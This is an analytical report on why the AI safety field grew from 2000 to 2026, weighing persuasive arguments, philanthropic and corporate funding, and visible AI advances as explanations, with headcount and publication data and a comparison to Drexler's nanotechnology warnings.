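# Why AI safety grew: ideas, money and AI progress as competing explanations

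## The question and the three explanations

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to stop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing severe harm, including by acting against human intentions. Much of it concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A handful of people worked on AI safety in 2000. By 2025 more than a thousand worked on it full-time, and several governments had set up AI safety institutes.

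People disagree about why AI safety grew. The ideas explanation is that the field's arguments persuaded people. The money explanation is that donors, companies or governments paid for the growth. The capability explanation is that visible advances in AI made concerns about safety credible. The answer affects how much the field's size should count as evidence for its arguments. If a thousand people examined an argument and changed careers because of it, that lends the argument some support. Their career changes lend it much less if they mostly moved for the salaries.

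A few names recur throughout this report. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, under another name, to speed up the arrival of AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task. It turned to the dangers of such AI in 2005, according to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, and many AI safety donors and workers came from it. Open Philanthropy, the largest AI safety funder, draws mainly on the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, backed effective altruist causes until it went bankrupt in November 2022. OpenAI began as a non-profit laboratory in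 2015 and released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Former OpenAI staff started Anthropic, a rival company that makes the Claude models, in 2021.

### What counts as the field, and as growth

There is no agreed definition of AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a broad one that includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems, such as studies of biased algorithms, privacy and misinformation. But they also show that people in the field often talk as if it dealt only with catastrophic risks from future systems, which leaves bias and privacy to a neighbouring field, AI ethics. The choice of definition affects which projects attract funding and which researchers governments treat as experts. It also changes what needs explaining, because the broad definition includes many academics who were not influenced by Yudkowsky or funded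 by effective altruist donors. Accounts of AI safety's growth from almost nothing, and the dispute over its causes, concern the narrower field.

Even the narrower field has grown in several senses. One can count its organisations, research papers, money or people, usually counting people in full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one). One can also ask how much the field has influenced governments and the public, which is harder to measure and may matter most.

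*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset of 323 events between 2005 and mid-2026, shows money and research attention arriving years apart. For interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, it records 657 papers in 2025 but only about $1 million in grants over the whole period. For evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities, it records no itemised grants before 2024 and then about $97 million, nearly all of it within two years and mostly from governments. Part of the interpretability gap exists because grant totals leave out what companies such as Anthropic spend on their own researchers. Still, a cause that explains the papers in one area may have little to do with the money in another.

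Paper counts are also hard to interpret because some safety research has become ordinary commercial work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the outputs that people prefer, began partly as safety research and then became a standard step in building commercial chatbots. In the same dataset, papers on RLHF rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. That increase could be classified as growth in AI safety or in the AI industry. *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir by a researcher who spent twelve years arguing about AI risk, reports that many people who took up such work had not seriously engaged with the worry about extinction.

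### Ideas

The case for ideas rests on the early years, when there was little money and no AI impressive enough to cause alarm. In 2005, for example, MIRI's staff changed the institute's mission because they had come to think that an AI far beyond human ability could wipe out humanity.

In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews attended an effective altruism conference and found that AI risk dominated it. He wrote an article regretting that a promising movement had fallen for speculation about a technology that did not exist. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) retracts that judgement. Two of the people he met there, Chris Olah and Buck Shlegeris, staked their careers on AI before there was much progress to see. Olah went on to co-found Anthropic, and Shlegeris founded the safety group Redwood Research. Matthews now works for the organization formerly called Open Philanthropy,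 so he is not a neutral source, though the retraction contradicts a view he had published.

People in the field tend to give ideas much of the credit for its growth, though often with a qualification. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, attributes most concrete progress to dozens of people working behind the scenes for years. He adds that writings on AI risk had influenced many of them long before. He thinks public argument may be necessary but is far from sufficient.

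Someone can believe that AI safety grew because its arguments persuaded people without believing that those arguments were sound. *Whose Safety?* (2026) follows the scholars Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres in tracing the field to several overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and through them to the eugenics tradition. Whether or not that history is right, it also treats shared beliefs as what drew people together.

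The central argument for AI safety is old, which is a problem for the view that ideas drove the field's growth. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* recalls that the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people. No field formed for forty years after that. A defender of the ideas explanation can reply that the early warnings were undeveloped. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a scholarly history, calls most thinking on the subject before 2000 extremely speculative, and Alan Turing admitted to having no very convincing positive arguments for his own views on machine intelligence. This reply has some force, but it doesn't settle whether the field grew after 2000 because of better arguments or better computers.

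### Money

Someone persuaded by the arguments for AI safety still needs a salary to work on it full-time. Campos and Schiff, whose chapter is the fullest scholarly account of the field's philanthropy, write that the effect of Open Philanthropy's sustained funding is "difficult to overstate". The funding paid for training young researchers, running conferences, keeping existing institutes open and starting new ones. Rich technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the result as a pipeline of talent into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US federal government.

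The funders had reason to expect their money to help the field grow. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017) examined eight fields and movements, including bioethics, American geriatrics and the conservative legal movement, with particular interest in cases where philanthropists had tried to enlarge them. Its main lesson, as Open Philanthropy summarised it, was that the obvious methods often work, and a young field tends to grow when funders pay for workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres. Cases picked in this way cannot show how the same fields would have fared without the money, so the study is stronger evidence that funding helps a field grow than that it determines whether the field grows.

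Scholars, funders and hostile critics all hold some version of this explanation, but they mean different things by it. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, an academic study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, argues that money worked together with web forums, career advice and prize competitions to bind a community and spread its ideas. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, put it far more bluntly, calling public distrust of AI manufactured, according to Fortune (2025).

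Another version of the money explanation focuses on companies rather than donors. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies flood public debate with potential future risks, whereas cigarette makers sowed doubt about present ones. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion seventeen days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on existential dangers. The timing is suggestive but weak evidence, since a company can both believe a warning and profit from it. The two versions also predict different kinds of field, since donors who fear extinction would fund independent critics of the companies, while companies that want a sales pitch would not.

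### AI progress

Until late 2022, most AI researchers could know the arguments and carry on as before. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, describes reading a draft of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book on losing control of AI. He understood its case but changed nothing, because human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away. After ChatGPT and its successor model GPT-4 were released, his estimate fell to between 5 and 20 years, and the worry became urgent. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, changed his view in a similar way during the same months. Bengio told TIME that they had reached their conclusions without talking to each other.

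The capability explanation is most convincing in cases like these, where eminent people who had built careers in AI and did not need safety grants changed their views as the technology advanced. It appeals to these converts and also to sceptics of the safety movement. Henry, a commenter on Matthews's essay, suggests that the Pope and the United Nations might have issued the same warnings about AI anyway, given the progress of language models and decades of films about murderous computers.

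AI progress alone cannot explain who became worried about AI. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, saw the same systems they did, but Fortune (2026) reports that he does not think today's AI poses catastrophic risks.

### Four terms for thinking about causes

A counterfactual is what would have happened if a given cause had been absent. If a friend drives you to the station and you catch your train, but the bus would also have got you there in time, the lift made no difference to whether you caught it. Campos and Schiff describe a long dispute of this kind over the $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in 2017. Some in the movement say the grant helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up dangerous technology. Defenders answer that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere with little delay, and that the grant may have helped get safety concerns heard there.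 Neither side can test its claim, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the grant.

A confounder is a third factor that affects both a supposed cause and its supposed effect. Rain, for example, increases both umbrella sales and road accidents, so banning umbrellas would not prevent accidents. If safety grants and safety papers both jumped in 2023, the grants may have led to the papers, or the release of ChatGPT may have led to both.

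A natural experiment is an event that nobody planned as a test but that helps show the effect of one possible cause by changing it. For example, if a landslide closes the road past a café, the owner learns how much trade came from passing cars. The collapse of FTX removed a large donor for reasons unrelated to AI, so it would be a good natural experiment if ChatGPT had not appeared in the same month.

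Feedback occurs when an effect strengthens its own cause, as when a busy restaurant draws in passers-by and becomes busier, and public alarm can grow in this way. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about extinction, his post drew over 100 million views. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares it with a nearly identical post by Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI in May 2024, which drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg attributes the difference to public anger at data centres, which had become majority opinion between the two posts, and to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people meet it, whether or not it is true. AI had also become far more capable by the time of Coxon's post, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference was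 due to the cascade, though it does show that reach is a poor measure of an argument's quality.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

Each of the three supposed causes also affects the others. AI progress persuades donors as well as scientists, and some of the money donors then give is spent on spreading the argument. ControlAI, a campaign group, sponsored an episode of the YouTube series *SciShow* that drew 1.8 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Viewers who came away worried were responding to an argument, but it reached them through ControlAI's sponsorship.

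AI progress makes worries about AI more credible, but it also makes people rich, and they can fund work on safety. Anthropic's co-founders, for example, have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. If AI capabilities and safety funding surged together, the money and AI progress explanations would therefore fit the evidence equally well.

Ideas about AI safety may even have sped up AI progress. Campos and Schiff report that Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, to Peter Thiel, who was then MIRI's lead donor and became DeepMind's first investor. Another commenter on Matthews's essay, who admits to not having studied the history, suggests that early safety thinking may have made the race between AI companies start sooner and run faster. If so, safety arguments caused part of the AI progress that looks like an outside shock.

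Sometimes a change needs two causes at once. In an interview with Obsolete, Bengio says that Russell's book had taught him that making AI safe was not easy, and that when his timeline shortened it was like "one plus one equals two". He might not have turned to AI safety if he hadn't read the book or if ChatGPT hadn't been released. When both causes are needed, it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the change each one caused.

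### What each explanation predicts

The explanations can still be tested against each other because, in their pure forms, they make different predictions about when AI safety would grow, what would happen if it lost a funder, and how comparable warnings elsewhere would fare.

| Explanation | Order in time | When money disappears | Similar warnings about other technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Committed people appear before large grants and before impressive AI | Most stay and carry on with less | A well-argued warning gathers a field even if backers are few and the technology is slow |
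| Money | Grants come first; jobs, organisations and papers follow | The field shrinks within a few years | Warnings with rich backers become fields; equally good ones without backers do not |
| Capability | Growth follows striking AI releases, including among people whom no safety donor pays | New funders step in as long as AI keeps advancing | A warning fades if the technology stalls, however good the argument or rich the backers |

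Timing is the easiest of these to check but also the easiest to misread, because a donor who expects AI to advance will pay before it does. Early grants can therefore reflect a forecast about capability as much as an independent effect of money. The loss of a funder is better evidence, provided that no other funder fills the gap and nothing else changes at the same time. Other technologies provide the widest range of comparisons, though no two warnings are alike. The most useful case would be one in which similar people made a similar argument and found some money, but the technology did not arrive.

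## How fast the field grew, set against advances in AI, 2000–2026

Nobody keeps an official count of the people who work on AI safety. The most detailed estimate, Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), puts the field at about 400 full-time-equivalent workers in 2022 and 1,100 in September 2025. It separates technical workers, who research AI systems themselves, from non-technical workers, who deal with policy, governance and advocacy.

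| | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

The last column gives the constant yearly growth rate that would turn the first figure into the second. For example, technical work doubled in three years, which requires growth of 26 per cent a year because 1.26 × 1.26 × 1.26 is about 2.

McAleese found organisations for the 2025 count through Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. Curves drawn back to 2010 give longer-run growth of 21 per cent a year for technical staff and 24 per cent for technical organisations. The figure for non-technical work is about 30 per cent, but it comes from a straight-line fit. A straight line adds the same number of people every year, so its percentage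 growth falls over time and no single rate describes it.

AI research as a whole was growing about as fast as the technical safety workforce. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts 1,206 papers at leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, an increase of about 26 per cent a year. One of the five conferences did not meet in 2014, so these figures slightly overstate the growth. This compares papers with people, but it suggests that the technical safety workforce may have grown little faster than the field as a whole.

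### Problems with the headcount

The curves back to 2010 rest on the crude assumption that every organisation had its 2025 staff from the year it opened. Google DeepMind therefore contributes 30 safety researchers in 2010, its first year. MIRI contributes 10 from 2000, although it spent its first five years trying to speed AI up. Adding the rows gives 56 technical FTEs in 2015, which is almost certainly too many. Because the early numbers are too high, the long-run growth rate is probably too low.

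The 2022 and 2025 lists also differ in what they include. The 2022 list had about 20 technical organisations, plus roughly 80 people outside them, such as independent researchers and academics. The 2025 table has no category for such people, but it includes 39 organisations founded by the end of 2022. Those 39 have 386 staff in the 2025 table, compared with the 2022 list's total of 300. If 386 were the right figure for 2022, technical growth since then would be only 16 per cent a year. That is probably too low, because it assumes that none of the 39 has grown since 2022. The true rate could be above or below 26 per cent.

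The non-technical figures are even less reliable. Organisations that already existed by the end of 2022 account for 294 of the non-technical FTEs in the 2025 table, but the 2022 estimate was only 100 in total. Either these organisations roughly tripled in size within three years or the later count was looser, and there is direct evidence for the second explanation. The 2025 table gives 25 FTEs to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute that also studies the ethics and culture of AI. A researcher there replied that perhaps a quarter of that work was relevant to risks from highly advanced AI, and McAleese accepted that some of the estimates might be too high. Starting from 294 instead of 100 lowers the estimated growth rate from 71 to 19 per cent a year.

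Some of the increase in policy work is real. McAleese found 45 researchers who listed "AI governance" as an interest on Google Scholar in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025. This count doesn't depend on anyone's list of organisations, but researchers choose their own labels, so part of the rise could be due to the term becoming more fashionable.

Other readers thought the total was too low. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which the table lists as having 10 technical FTEs, put the center's real number at about 18. The researcher also objected that the method counts only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, so it misses many Chinese groups and academics who work on safety without using the label. McAleese agreed with the first point and asked for names of missing organisations.

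Publication records support the objection. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-data project at Georgetown University, tracks English-language articles under a very broad definition of AI safety. According to ETO's *AI safety* page, the three most prolific organisations between 2019 and 2024 were Carnegie Mellon University, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, none of which has an entry in the technical headcount. Over the same period, the number of articles with an American author rose by 66 per cent and those with a Chinese author by 365 per cent.

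These omissions could bias the headcount towards ideas and money, rather than AI progress, as explanations for the field's growth. People at self-described AI safety organisations are the most likely to have encountered the movement's arguments and received its donors' money. The headcount is less likely to include a professor in Beijing who began testing language models because they had become important.

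No published headcount for 2026 uses McAleese's method. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, from 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation close to effective altruism, estimates that "only a few thousand people" focus on the most important challenges from AI. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, gives a similar range for work on misalignment alone, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. He is confident that the number is in the thousands rather than the tens of thousands, and mentions newer, unpublished estimates. Both figures may include people whom McAleese left out, so they don't show that the field has doubled or tripled since 2025.

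### New organisations and AI milestones

Founding dates are easier to check than staff numbers, so the table below sets those in McAleese's two lists beside well-known advances in AI. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* is the source for the last column, which gives the number of safety papers at the three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS).

| Period | Advance in AI | New technical organisations | New non-technical organisations | Safety papers |
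|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2011 | | 4 | 1 | |
| 2012–2015 | AlexNet (2012) | 1 | 5 | |
| 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol (March) | 5 | 2 | |
| 2017–2019 | | 3 | 9 | 9 (2019 only) |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 3 | 2 | 26 |
| 2021 | | 9 | 2 | 31 |
| 2022 | ChatGPT (30 November) | 14 | 4 | 48 |
| 2023 | GPT-4 (March) | 10 | 7 | 101 |
| 2024 | | 15 | 11 | 370 |
| 2025 | AI agents spread | 5 (to September) | 2 (to September) | 744 |
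| 2026 | AI agents improve further | | | 999 (without NeurIPS) |

AlexNet, an image-recognition program, won a 2012 contest and set off the boom in deep learning, the method behind most later advances. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could write passable prose and attempt many tasks without special training for each. AI agents carry out long tasks, such as writing software, with little supervision.

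The surge in technical organisations began before ChatGPT was released. Three opened in 2020, nine in 2021 and 14 in 2022, including Anthropic, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. Another 25 opened in the two years after the release, compared with 23 in the two years before. Organisations founded by the end of 2022 still employed about 60 per cent of the technical workforce in 2025. ChatGPT may have helped them hire, but it cannot explain why most of them were founded.

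By contrast, the number of new non-technical organisations tripled, from six in 2021 and 2022 to 18 in 2023 and 2024. Those that opened from 2023 onwards had about 195 FTEs in 2025, 85 of them at three public bodies: the European AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Much of the acceleration in policy work after ChatGPT therefore came from governments creating their own offices.

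Policy work also had an earlier, smaller wave of growth. Nine non-technical organisations opened between 2017 and 2019, compared with three technical ones. Several, such as the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, study the social effects of AI broadly, and a stricter definition of AI safety would class them as AI ethics organisations.

The earlier milestones were followed by less growth. Only one technical organisation in the table opened in the three years after AlexNet. Five are dated 2016, the year of AlphaGo's victory, but one of these is OpenAI, which announced its founding in December 2015. Only three more opened from 2017 to 2019. If any striking advance were enough to make people start safety organisations, more should have opened after AlphaGo. A defender of the capability explanation could answer that a program that plays only Go is weak evidence about general intelligence,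 whereas GPT-3 could attempt almost any task expressed in words.

The technical table records only three closures, all in 2024, so the tally probably misses organisations that failed earlier and makes the 2010s look emptier than they were. A row can represent Anthropic, with 40 technical FTEs, or a single independent researcher. Founding dates also hide changes of direction. Benjamin Todd's *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (2024) summarised more than 25 conversations, mostly with senior people in the field, and attributed the growth in AI safety partly to existing groups that had moved into it. One of them, a research group called Rethink Priorities, started an AI policy think tank, but the headcount lists the group under 2018.

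### Research papers

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched three academic databases and found a marked increase in AI safety research from 2015. There were very few papers on AI policy until 2018. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, finds increasing growth since 2016 and assumes that the spread of deep learning partly caused this.

Both studies define safety broadly, which affects what their trends mean. Most of the growth that Juric and colleagues found came from work on making AI decisions easier to explain, with contributions from ethics and from protecting systems against deliberately misleading inputs. They attribute this growth mainly to the use of AI in areas such as medicine and transport. Topics closer to fears of losing control, such as whether operators could safely interrupt an AI system, attracted far fewer papers. Juric and colleagues also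 note that much work in the area appeared only on blogs and that MIRI had decided not to publish most of its research. Counts from database searches therefore include the engineers who were making AI usable but leave out many of the people who feared it most.

The big increase comes later in narrower counts. In the three-conference series, safety papers rose from 48 in 2022 to 101 in 2023 and 370 in 2024. *Whose Safety?* applied a similar definition to ten conferences and found 160 papers in 2023 and 580 in 2024, nearly the same proportional increase. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both projects used language models from the same company, DeepSeek, to sort papers into the same four categories. *Whose Safety?* also repeated its classification on samples with a second model from another company. The two models' results matched well on which papers to keep at the first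 screening, but less well on whether safety was central to a paper.

The conferences were also growing. Safety papers made up 0.7 per cent of those accepted at the three conferences in 2020. If that share had stayed the same, the conferences would have accepted about 87 safety papers in 2025, but they accepted 744. Most of the increase therefore came from safety taking up a larger share of AI research. That share reached 8.3 per cent in 2026, not counting that year's NeurIPS papers, which were not yet in the data.

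AI ethics is a useful comparison because its researchers also study harm from AI and saw the same advances. At the ten conferences covered by *Whose Safety?*, ethics stayed between 5 and 7 per cent of papers from 2020 to 2025, while safety rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent and overtook it. General alarm about AI after ChatGPT should have raised both shares. Something favoured safety in particular, which could have been its arguments, its funding or how convenient it is to test language models for safety problems.

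Under a broader definition, safety looks bigger and its growth slower. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 articles between 2018 and 2023. The yearly number rose by 312 per cent, or about 33 per cent a year, with an especially large jump in 2023. Even so, safety made up only about 2 per cent of AI research. Definitions also change the count among papers at the same conferences. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, counted work on general reliability as safety. *Whose Safety?* matched 1,882 of these safety papers with its own data, where a narrower screening had classed only 27 per cent of them as safety. It had classed most of the rest as reliability or ordinary machine learning.

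The number of safety papers at the three conferences also grew much faster than the workforce, rising more than fifteenfold between 2022 and 2025 while McAleese's technical headcount doubled. The difference could be explained by people outside the dedicated safety organisations writing most of the new papers, and *How much of ML research is about AI safety* gives evidence for this. It searched each paper's affiliations and acknowledgements for known safety organisations, AI companies, training programmes and funders, and found a link in five of the nine papers from 2019 but only 150 of the 954 it could check from 2026.

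Safety donors seem to have paid directly for only a small part of the recent growth in conference papers, which is a problem for the simplest version of the money explanation. The search probably missed some links (its authors estimate that it missed about 10 per cent of affiliations), but an error of that size would not change this conclusion. Donors may still have influenced the growth indirectly, for example by paying for early work that later researchers took up. As with RLHF, a paper can also count as safety research even if its authors don't share the field's concerns.

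### What timing can and cannot show

ChatGPT did not cause the founding of technical organisations in 2021 and most of 2022, because it had not yet been released. It could have caused the jump in papers in 2024. Conferences take submissions several months before they meet, so many papers presented in 2023 came from projects that began before ChatGPT appeared, and 2024 was the first year in which researchers had had ample time to react to it.

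Founding dates also lag behind the decisions that led to them, because founders need time to find colleagues and money. An organisation that opened in early 2021 may reflect a decision made in 2020 or before. GPT-3 appeared in the middle of 2020, early enough to have influenced many of the new organisations but perhaps too late for the first of them. Staff at AI companies could also see models improve before the public did, so an advance may have influenced them before its release. This applies most obviously to Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, the company that made GPT-3.

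The 2021–2022 wave is hard to attribute to GPT-3 alone, because AI safety funding was also becoming easier to get in those years, partly from FTX. Yearly counts cannot separate the effects of two causes that happened at the same time, and donors may themselves have been reacting to GPT-3.

The difference between technical and policy organisations is a little more informative. GPT-3 impressed mainly people who followed AI closely, and a wave of technical organisations came after it. Policy organisations and government offices came after ChatGPT, which impressed almost everyone. The capability explanation predicts this order, since it implies that people act when AI starts to impress them. The money explanation can also account for it if private donors preferred to start with technical research and governments began to pay only once their voters had noticed AI.

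The influence of ideas is harder to date than that of money or AI progress. An argument available since 2005 cannot by itself explain why growth quickened in 2021, but it could explain why some people reacted to GPT-3 by starting safety organisations while others started companies. The dates support the ideas explanation most strongly for the field's beginnings. MIRI turned to the dangers of AI in 2005, the year the Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford and seven years before AlexNet.

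## Nanotechnology, 1986–2015: a similar warning that never became a field

In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler, then a research affiliate at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, published *Engines of Creation*, a popular book about machines that could build almost anything molecule by molecule. The book brought the word "nanotechnology" into general use. One chapter described how such machines might destroy life on Earth, and it also covered AI. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, quotes the chapter's claim that self-copying machines and "thinking machines pose basic threats to people and to life on Earth". Drexler published both warnings fourteen years before MIRI existed, but only the one about AI grew into a field.

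### Molecular manufacturing and grey goo

Chemists usually mix substances and let the molecules collide at random. Drexler proposed tiny machines, which he called assemblers, that would hold reactive molecules in position to bond. His later designs put this machinery inside a desktop factory, where small devices would join molecules into parts and larger ones would join the parts into finished products. He called the process molecular manufacturing, and later atomically precise manufacturing.

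Such a factory could also build another factory. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) lists Drexler's estimate that production equipment could double itself in under 10,000 seconds (about two hours and 47 minutes). At that rate, one kilogram of equipment would become about 400 kilograms after a day and more than 60,000 tonnes after three days, provided it never ran short of materials or energy.

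This kind of runaway growth is called "grey goo". In Drexler's scenario, self-copying machines tougher than any bacterium spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. He thought people could prepare for the danger, for example by building defenses that worked like an immune system for the whole planet. In the late 1980s he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to prepare society for the technology. Like MIRI in its first years, the institute also wanted the technology to arrive.

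### Joy's article and the federal programme

The warning reached a wide audience in April 2000, when the magazine *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us* by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) argued that nanotechnology, genetic engineering and robotics were more dangerous than earlier technologies because their products could copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He thought Drexler's defensive system might itself attack living things, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up some lines of research.

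Joy had read *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s and found it reassuring. He spoke about the ethical issues at a Foresight conference in 1989, but physicists then persuaded him that the technology might not work, or at least not soon. In 1999 a physicist friend told him that electronic components made from single molecules had become practical. Joy reread the book and was dismayed by how little he remembered of its long section on dangers. Like Bengio after ChatGPT, he already knew the argument and acted on it when the technology seemed close. But the progress Joy had heard about did not lead to assemblers, and the decisive breakthrough he expected within about 20 years had not come by 2020.

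Bennett and Sarewitz (2005), in *Too Little, Too Late?*, count 183 mentions of nanotechnology in popular print media in 1999, 423 in 2000 and more than 1,750 in 2003. They partly credit Joy for the increase, but the US government also launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, with funding of $270 million. By 2004 federal spending had reached $961 million a year.

Almost none of this money went to Drexler's project. Most of it paid for chemistry, physics and materials science at very small scales, and Bennett and Sarewitz suspect that some scientists relabelled existing work to attract grants. The physicist Richard Jones later argued against regarding nanotechnology as a new scientific field, in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?* (2011).

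The initiative's director, Mikhail Roco, and its best-known scientific supporter, the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley, were openly hostile to Drexler's ideas. Bennett and Sarewitz suggest, in what they admit is speculation, that scientists had to declare runaway self-copying machines impossible because otherwise there would be a strong case for stopping some research, which scientists found unthinkable.

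A draft of Congress's 2003 nanotechnology act called for an independent study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, but the final version required a study only of "molecular self-assembly", which chemists had already achieved. The New Atlantis, in a 2004 article sympathetic to Drexler, reported that an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, admitted asking a senator's staff to remove the original study. It also argued that politicians believed they were funding Drexler's vision rather than modest products such as stain-resistant trousers. If so, his ideas helped win funding for the programme, even though it then excluded them.

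### The Drexler–Smalley debate

Smalley had set out his scientific objections in *Scientific American* in 2001. He argued that to control a reaction, an assembler would have to guide several atoms at once, using a separate "finger" for each. Because the fingers would be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held.

Drexler replied in an open letter, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed in December 2003 with three further letters. He wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. He argued that an assembler could work like enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines in living cells, which bring whole molecules together without gripping each atom.

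Smalley answered that this left Drexler with two bad options. If the assembler used something like enzymes, it would need water, and it could not make steel, silicon or most other materials of modern technology. If it worked without water, it would need a kind of chemistry that nobody knew how to do. Drexler chose the second. He said his factories would contain no enzymes, and that positioning molecules precisely would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. Smalley replied that a robot arm pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, and he expected the list of reactions that worked reliably to be very short.

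Smalley's original argument attacked a design that Drexler had not put forward, and his claim about water was too strong. The Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?* points out that some enzymes work in organic solvents, and a few even on vapours. But Drexler relied on theory and could not cite a working device. The best evidence the institute offers for his kind of chemistry is a set of computer calculations, such as one for adding a carbon atom to a diamond surface.

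Official reviews did not settle the question either. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society reported seeing no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. In 2006 reviewers for the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations, but they did not think anyone could yet use them to predict what future factories would do. They recommended funding experiments.

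Smalley's last letter to Drexler was mostly about fear. He had read 30 essays by Houston schoolchildren, nearly half of whom assumed that self-copying robots were possible, and most were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he wrote. Baum reports that Smalley also thought talk of dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology. *Bounding an emerging technology* (Kaplan and Radin, 2011) treats the debate as part of a political struggle over whose research counted as nanotechnology, with funding and legislation at stake.

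### From grey goo to nanoparticles

According to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), Drexler himself played down grey goo in a paper published in June 2004, explaining that molecular manufacturing did not need free-roaming machines that copied themselves. Runaway machines remained physically possible, but someone would have to design them deliberately. He now considered weapons made in molecular factories a more pressing danger.

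Meanwhile, other critics had turned to existing products. Manufacturers were putting very small particles into sunscreens and fabrics, and scientists could test whether these harmed people or the environment. In 1999 the ETC Group, which had campaigned against genetically modified crops, raised questions about health, the environment and who would profit. By 2004 several safety studies were under way, and some critics wanted a moratorium on all nanotechnology research.

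A small academic field did form around the social effects of nanotechnology. The National Science Foundation spent about $10 million on it in the initiative's first four years, less than 0.4 per cent of federal spending on nanotechnology, and then planned a research centre to receive about $2.6 million a year. Bennett and Sarewitz, who work in a neighbouring discipline, found that scholars ignored the subject throughout the 1990s and took it up only when federal grants appeared in about 2001. This is good evidence for one part of the money explanation, that grants draw scholars to a subject.

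The new field largely ignored Drexler's machines. Open Philanthropy heard that little of the field's work concerned molecular manufacturing, as opposed to nanomaterials, and that people who study responsible innovation see the Drexler–Smalley episode as a warning against dwelling on distant technologies. The 2003 act directed researchers to consider how nanotechnology might help to create AI "which exceeds human capacity", but no wave of AI safety organisations followed. Bennett and Sarewitz attribute the clause to a single member of Congress.

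### Did the technology's failure to arrive decide the matter?

The simplest reason grey goo did not become a field is that nobody built an assembler. Ben Snodin, a researcher with a relevant doctorate, reviewed the technology's progress in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* (2022). IBM scientists moved individual atoms with a microscope in 1989, and Snodin thinks the technique has not improved very much since. His rough guess is that science has come perhaps 10 per cent of the way to atomically precise manufacturing in 35 years. AI advanced faster, going from AlexNet to ChatGPT in ten years.

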